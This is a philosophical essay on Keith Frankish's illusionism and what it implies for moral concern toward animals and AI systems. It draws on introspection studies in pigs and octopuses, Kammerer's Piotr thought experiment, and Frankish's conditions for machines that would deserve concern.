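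Researchers might do better with an animal that could report its feelings. Browning and Veit, in *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, argue that some animals can already do this to a degree. They mention apes, parrots and dogs that have learned symbols, some of which seem to name the animal's own desires. They also mention pigs that learned to press a lever to signal anxiety. The pigs pressed it whether the cause was a drug, a strange object or the expectation of an electric shock. The variety matters because these causes have little in common except the state they produce in the pig.

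So the pigs may well have been responding to their own anxiety. In Kammerer and Frankish's terms, they discriminated a state, but we can't tell from their lever presses how, if at all, they characterised it. A pig that registered "this type again" would press just as reliably as one that believed it had an indescribable inner dread, so it is hard to see how we could tell them apart with a lever task.

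Browning and Veit recommend combining several independent tests that use different senses and rest on different assumptions. They also suggest asking which animals would benefit from introspection, since complex cognition takes a lot of resources and many animals have no use for it. They think social animals may need different capacities from solitary ones. This fits Frankish's suggestion that monitoring one's own reactions is useful to a reflective, social creature. It also gives some reason to look at apes, elephants or crows before mostly solitary animals such as octopuses.

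In *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making* (2023), the psychologist Jennifer Mather looks for cases in which cephalopods such as octopuses and cuttlefish evaluate their situation before acting instead of reacting automatically. Octopuses tend their wounds and carry coconut shells to use later as shelter. Cuttlefish can delay gratification, and males sometimes deceive others by imitating a female's skin display. Mather concludes that such cases suggest when introspection might be occurring but reveal little about the process. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because an octopus could plan for shelter without representing its plan. Kammerer and Frankish say that finding introspection in cephalopods would be especially exciting, because it would probably have evolved separately from ours and might work very differently.

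### Narrower lines than Frankish's

Some theorists with views like Frankish's say which animals they would include. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose "magic show" Frankish discussed in 2016, limits sentience to mammals and birds. He thinks sentience depends on feedback loops between an animal's sensory signals and its responses to them, and that warm-blooded brains made these loops possible.

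Humphrey doesn't take clever behaviour as proof of sensation, partly because of his work in the 1960s with Helen, a rhesus monkey. Surgeons in Lawrence Weiskrantz's laboratory at Cambridge had removed her primary visual cortex. As Rosenthal recounts, she learned to move around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in the air, although humans with such damage have no conscious vision in the affected area. If Helen could do all that without visual sensation, an octopus might hunt expertly without any sensation. Frankish can accept the comparison without adopting Humphrey's line between animals that have experiences and those that don't, because he doesn't make experience depend on the magic show.

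On David Rosenthal's reading, Daniel Dennett excluded even more animals, concluding that nonhuman animals are probably never in conscious states. Dennett held that a state is conscious only if it has suitable effects on later action and memory, chiefly the ability to report it in words. Animals can't give such reports, and he distrusted substitutes such as pressing a button, because an animal might have been trained to press it in response to an unconscious state. In later interviews Dennett seems more willing to accept that some animals are conscious.

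Rosenthal objects that Dennett confused a way of detecting conscious states with what makes them conscious. People neither report nor act on most of their conscious states. Rosenthal also argues that Dennett's theory conflicts with Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to whatever produces it. People often act on desires they sincerely deny having, so the stance commits Dennett to unconscious mental states, but his theory counts unconscious states as only drafts of mental ones. Dennett acknowledged the conflict.

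The first objection seems right. Rosenthal prefers a higher-order theory, and he argues that many animals have the thoughts it requires, because they have to learn which sights go with which sounds. Even if he is right, an animal could think that it is seeing something without thinking that the seeing has a private quality.

Dennett's restriction is more plausible as a claim about the illusion. He doubted that an animal without language could have thoughts about its own mental states. If he was right, no such animal could believe that its pain has a private quality, however much the pain mattered to it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano would disagree in part, because he thinks any animal that can direct its own attention needs a simplified model of attention, and he expects most mammals and birds to have one. On his account, that model is why humans are convinced they have a non-physical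 inner awareness, but the doctrines people build on that conviction, such as belief in a ghostly soul, are presumably unique to humans. Dennett disagreed with Graziano in 2020, suggesting that dogs could manage without such a model.

Frankish does not list the species that have the illusion. He presumably thinks bats have little self-knowledge, since he has given a talk called "Why We Can Know What It's Like to Be a Bat and Bats Can't". Probably no other animal shares all the cultural components of the human illusion, but an ape or a dog might still have a simplified model of its own reactions. Whether that is enough for the illusion depends on how far an animal can be disposed to believe in phenomenal properties without the concepts to state that belief. Frankish has not said how much of this disposition the illusion requires.

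## Moral concern for animals and machines without phenomenal properties

Frankish doesn't think an animal needs the illusion to deserve moral concern. It doesn't need phenomenal properties either, since on his view nothing has them. But many people think those properties are what make suffering bad, and Kammerer, who is also an illusionist, has argued that illusionists can't easily dismiss this view.

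### Piotr and his zombie twin

In 2019 Kammerer described an imaginary man called Piotr, who has real phenomenal states and a rare disease. Every night he wakes up and for one hour feels "the most excruciating pain one can imagine". He can't move or speak. Then he falls asleep, and by morning he has forgotten everything, and the pain has left no trace even in his unconscious dispositions. These hours seem terrible for Piotr. Because there are no screams, traumatic memories or later fears to explain why, it is natural to conclude that the feel of the pain makes them terrible.

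An illusionist thinks nobody has ever been in Piotr's state, but she can agree that it would be bad, just as an atheist can agree that hell would be bad. She then has to say how bad actual suffering is if it has no phenomenal feel. Dung summarises Kammerer's three options. If all value comes from phenomenal states, then nothing is good or bad. If only some of it does, torture and factory farming are probably less bad than we thought. If none of it does, she can keep her moral views, but she has to deny that Piotr's pain is bad because of its feel.

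Kammerer then adds a zombie twin, who is physically and functionally identical to Piotr but has no phenomenal states. The twin also lies paralysed every night, with the same desires and judgements. Kammerer grants that this is bad, but if feels are bad in themselves, he thinks the twin's condition is very unlikely to be exactly as bad as Piotr's. For the two to be equally bad, Piotr's suffering would need two separate grounds that each made it bad to the same degree, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence". According to illusionists, we are all in the twin's position, so our suffering would be less bad than we assumed.

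Frankish replies by describing how he tries to imagine Piotr's pain. He recalls the worst pain he has ever had, imagines something worse, and tells himself that it is irreducibly subjective. He compares this to imagining a creature animated by a vital force, which he does by picturing an ordinary living thing and adding a theory about it. If illusionism is true, the pain he recalled was a functional state, and so is the pain he attributes to Piotr. The zombie twin is in the same state. The two cases differ only in the "theoretical gloss", which doesn't affect how much the pain hurts.

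Frankish suggests that the twin's hour seems less bad because we imagine it differently. We think of a few large-scale desires and judgements instead of recalling a pain, and we rightly conclude that these desires and judgements are not as bad as agony. If we could imagine the twin's state in full detail, we would be imagining the same thing we recalled for Piotr.

Kammerer could answer that Frankish has imagined the case wrongly, and that Piotr's pain really has the properties that ours only seems to have. Frankish doubts that Piotr could detect the difference, since Piotr and his twin have the same introspective representations, which have the same effects. Perhaps Piotr is aware of his pain directly, without any representation. Frankish says he has no idea whether that would be worse, because on his view nobody has ever experienced it.

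Frankish assumes illusionism at almost every step of his reply to Kammerer. That is fair, because Kammerer's challenge is about what illusionists should believe. The reply gives illusionists a good reason not to lower their estimate of how bad suffering is, but a realist can still think that illusionists ought to lower it.

### Pain without reactions

Frankish also argues that Kammerer hasn't isolated the feel. Piotr can't move and won't remember, but he presumably still wants the pain to stop. To find out how bad the feel is by itself, we have to remove that desire and every other reaction. In this version, Piotr's heart isn't racing, his attention isn't fixed on his body, and he doesn't even believe that he is in pain. Psychologically he is just like a man resting comfortably, yet he is in agony. Frankish doesn't think he can imagine this, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than having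 all the reactions without the feel.

In a podcast interview from about 2022, Hear This Idea's *Keith Frankish on Illusionism about Consciousness*, Frankish makes the same point with a choice between two anaesthetics. The first blocks every reaction to pain but leaves the feel, so you chat happily and notice nothing wrong. The second removes the feel but leaves the reactions, so you are terrified and beg for help. Frankish would choose the first because he thinks the reactions are what matter. Robert Long, a philosopher who helped conduct the interview and finds the case for illusionism compelling, said he would choose the second, and the host said he was baffled.

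The bafflement probably supports Frankish's position more than any vote would. If we can't make sense of an agony that the subject neither notices nor minds, we may have no clear idea of a feel separate from its effects. But a physicalist realist can say that the feel and the reactions are never separate, so neither anaesthetic is possible. Frankish notes that Kammerer may not think of phenomenal pain as irreducibly subjective, in which case this argument may not apply to Kammerer's example.

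### Why pain is bad

Frankish himself holds that pain is bad because of how it affects us. Its badness consists in our reactions themselves, including helplessness, fear and desperation for relief. These reactions evolved because they teach animals to avoid harm.

Frankish thinks a functional state such as pain can be intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not because of other states it leads to. Creatures that can reflect also come to believe that they are in a bad state. He thinks this belief is justified because it reliably accompanies the features that make the state bad.

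Frankish illustrates the view with an example from Dennett. Americans may feel that a dollar has a value of its own, which Dennett calls "vim", while foreign notes are just paper exchangeable for dollars. What these Americans are sensing is what a dollar can buy. Someone who stops believing in phenomenal properties is in just as much pain as before, just as an American who learns that dollars have no vim is no poorer.

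People with the medical condition pain asymbolia report being in pain but say it doesn't bother them. Dung mentions it as a case in which there seems to be less reason to care about the pain. Frankish's account would predict this, although a realist could say that the unpleasant part of the pain's feel has disappeared along with the distress.

It is harder to say why these reactions should be bad. A reviewer asked Dung why a functional feature, such as the broadcasting of information in the brain, would be a basis for value. Dung answered with his argument that, if illusionism is true, our judgements about pain were about functional states all along. Frankish similarly says that everyone already counts pains as some of the clearest examples of bad states, and that everyday ethics doesn't need a theory of why. That seems enough for a whimpering dog, but it helps less with a creature that has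 only some of the reactions.

### Does sentience have special moral importance?

In 2022 Kammerer went further and argued that sentience, the capacity for phenomenal states, probably has no special moral importance. Dung defended its importance, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Kammerer argues against the view that a phenomenal pain matters much more than a very similar non-phenomenal one, but he doesn't claim that pain is unimportant. He compares the view he opposes to sexism, since men have rights but being male doesn't give them special rights that women lack.

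One of Kammerer's arguments is that there is often no fact about whether an animal is sentient. Suppose that human consciousness always involves both broadcasting information across the brain and a certain kind of activity in the frontal cortex. Some animals might have the broadcasting but no cortex. Kammerer thinks nothing in our concept of consciousness determines whether they count as conscious. He imagines meeting identical twins who both call themselves "Bob" and believing that Bob is one man. His belief wouldn't make the name refer to one twin rather than the other. If sentience is indeterminate in many animals, he argues, it can't have the moral importance people give it.

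According to Kammerer, Dung thinks that our concept of consciousness contains enough truths about what consciousness does to pick out a single property. Kammerer replies that the intuitions that might pick out this property conflict. Many people think they would stay conscious if silicon parts gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests that function matters, but many also think that a nation of people imitating a brain would not be conscious, which suggests that biology matters.

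In his other argument, Kammerer questions whether people are justified in believing that the feel of pain matters. They are sure that it does because introspection seems to show them so. But if introspection wrongly presents pain as non-physical and immediately known, it is unclear why they should trust it about value. Dung replies that people can reliably tell pain from the smell of hot chocolate by introspection. He thinks the judgement that pain is bad is similarly trustworthy, because it doesn't involve any claim about whether pain is physical. Kammerer answers that people's unusual certainty depended on the immediacy, which was an illusion. Similarly, someone who believes the Bible is infallible cannot accept finding an error in it the way someone who treats it as a fallible history can.

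Kammerer says both arguments could also apply to quasi-phenomenal states, the real states that introspection misdescribes, though he doesn't develop this idea. If they do apply, they are relevant to Frankish, who still holds that consciousness matters morally.

Frankish can probably accept most of the first argument. He already doubts that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious, and he doesn't need one, because he thinks moral concern can vary in kind and degree with the creature's reactions. He can also agree with Kammerer that a state doesn't matter more just because introspection misdescribes it. If a dog and a human reacted to an injury in exactly the same way, and only the human believed in a private feel, the injury itself would be equally bad for both. Dung wants to preserve what he calls the "seemingly all-important" difference between pain we can report and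 pain that is entirely unconscious. Frankish can preserve it only to the extent that unconscious pain affects the sufferer less.

The argument about justification is harder for him to answer. He says we are right to believe that pain is bad because the belief tracks the features that make it bad, but this assumes that they do make it bad. He would probably appeal to the agreement that pains are bad. That agreement supports only ordinary confidence, but Kammerer's argument mainly threatens a stronger kind.

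### Asking how to care

Frankish also thinks realism would make ethics unworkable. If an animal's moral claim depended on a property that only the animal could detect, we could never find out which animals had it. We couldn't trust our instincts either, because natural selection couldn't have tuned them to such a property. He compares this to basing economics on a hidden essence of money that is only loosely connected to what people will exchange for it.

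In the Hear This Idea interview, he conceded that this doesn't show realism is false. The facts that matter most in ethics might be ones we can't discover, which he called "a rather depressing thought". Long also suggested, following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that consciousness might help animals do certain things, such as learning across several senses, and that researchers could look for those abilities. Frankish replied that a non-physical feel could help only if it caused physical events in the brain that had no physical cause, and there is no evidence of such events. A realist who says the feel is physical avoids this problem but must still answer Frankish's earlier question about what is then left of the feel.

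The sharp line that Frankish thinks realism requires would also divide creatures that matter in themselves from creatures that don't. He would replace "Should we care about this creature?" with "How should we care about this creature?", and answer it by looking at the creature's sensitivities and reactions, which make up its place in consciousness space. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), he similarly suggested that it may be more useful to ask what abilities fish have and what preferences they show than to ask whether they "feel pain", and that we could decide their moral status on that basis. For example, a fish that strongly avoided injury but showed no sign of minding solitude would have a claim to be spared injury but not to be given company.

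Long asked what to do about an animal that has forty of the sixty dispositions that make up human suffering. Frankish said we would have to decide, guided by how close the animal is to the cases we are sure about. The 2017 notes suggest testing our intuitions by starting with a human-like mind and removing features until it no longer seems to matter, or by starting with a simple system and adding them. But someone who tries this may just be guessing when the inner light goes out, and Frankish wants to get rid of the picture of consciousness as an inner light.

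An animal's ability to introspect should also affect how we treat it. Introspection doesn't change how bad a pain is, but it can change how bad the animal's overall condition is. A person with a broken leg may lie awake worrying about her health, or may comfort herself with the thought that the leg will heal. A dog that can't reflect on its pain has neither the worry nor the comfort, so it isn't always better off than she is.

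Frankish says that research on consciousness can't settle trade-offs such as how much a hen's suffering should count against a human's convenience, and that no theory of consciousness could. He strongly opposes factory farming, but he says that we don't need a theory of consciousness to see that the animals aren't thriving, and that he has little to say to someone who doesn't care. In the interview he says that the problem in ethics is getting people to care about what matters, not identifying it. That may be true of pigs, but it is much less plausible for insects, since we don't yet know what, if anything, matters to them.

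### Preferences about one's own states

In the 2017 notes, Frankish also says that a system has moral weight only if it has preferences about its own internal states, not just about things outside it. This is hard to reconcile with his later view. We can describe a chess computer as preferring to win, but winning is external to it. The computer has no preferences about its internal states, so Frankish thinks it has no moral weight.

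Having a preference about an internal state seems to require representing that state, which is roughly introspection. If so, a dog that couldn't introspect would have no moral weight, however badly it was hurt. That conclusion contradicts the 2024 paper, which places the badness of pain in first-order reactions.

But the condition might require much less. A desire for relief is one of the reactions that make up pain, and a dog may have that desire just by being driven to do whatever makes the pain stop, without any separate representation of the pain. The torn paw is also part of the dog in a way that checkmate isn't part of the computer. On this reading, the dog has moral weight and the chess computer still doesn't.

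This reading also avoids a problem with taking the condition literally. Kammerer and Frankish mention that some existing AI architectures can represent which internal resources are available to them. A chess program that tracked its free memory and acted to preserve it would have a preference about its internal states in the same thin sense that it prefers to win, but few people would conclude that it therefore deserved moral concern. The dog has a whole pattern of aversive reactions that the program lacks, and that pattern seems to be what matters.

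Frankish's later remarks also fit this reading. In a podcast interview summarised by PRISM, online by September 2025, he links moral concern to a system's interests and its investment in its own continued existence. To make machines that deserved concern, he says, we would have to "create creatures that matter to themselves". An animal can matter to itself in this way without observing its own mind. Open Philanthropy compiled the 2017 notes, so "preferences" may not be Frankish's own word.

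### Machines

Frankish applies the same test to machines. In the Hear This Idea interview, the host described soldiers who took risks to protect robot dogs. Frankish said the robots show only superficial signs of distress, and that we understand real dogs partly through long experience of living with them. He expected it to be "a long time" before any AI was a serious candidate for the concern we give other mammals. He also worried that people would dismiss even a very sensitive AI as machinery.

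In *Future AI in the therapist's chair*, Frankish (2023) tells a story set in 2123 about such a machine. Eliza, an artificial person, seems to herself to have a private inner world. Her therapist explains that this impression comes from her self-monitoring systems, and she asks whether her existence has no value. He tells her that she deserves care because of her projects, her sensitivity and her caring responses to others.

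Kammerer and Frankish said in their 2023 paper that some AI systems already monitored themselves. They expected care robots to need mental concepts close to ours, while machines that communicate mainly with each other might introspect very differently. Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that their definition of introspection also covers ordinary self-regulation in systems that clearly don't introspect. Frankish, however, holds that even real introspection wouldn't be enough for moral concern.

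By 2025 Frankish was asking for something closer to artificial life. PRISM lists the conditions: the system must maintain itself, have goals that protect it, sense and act in several ways, and have rich reactions of attraction and aversion. He said large language models did not meet these conditions, called their interactions with the world "impoverished", and thought people were too ready to treat fluent language as a sign of consciousness.
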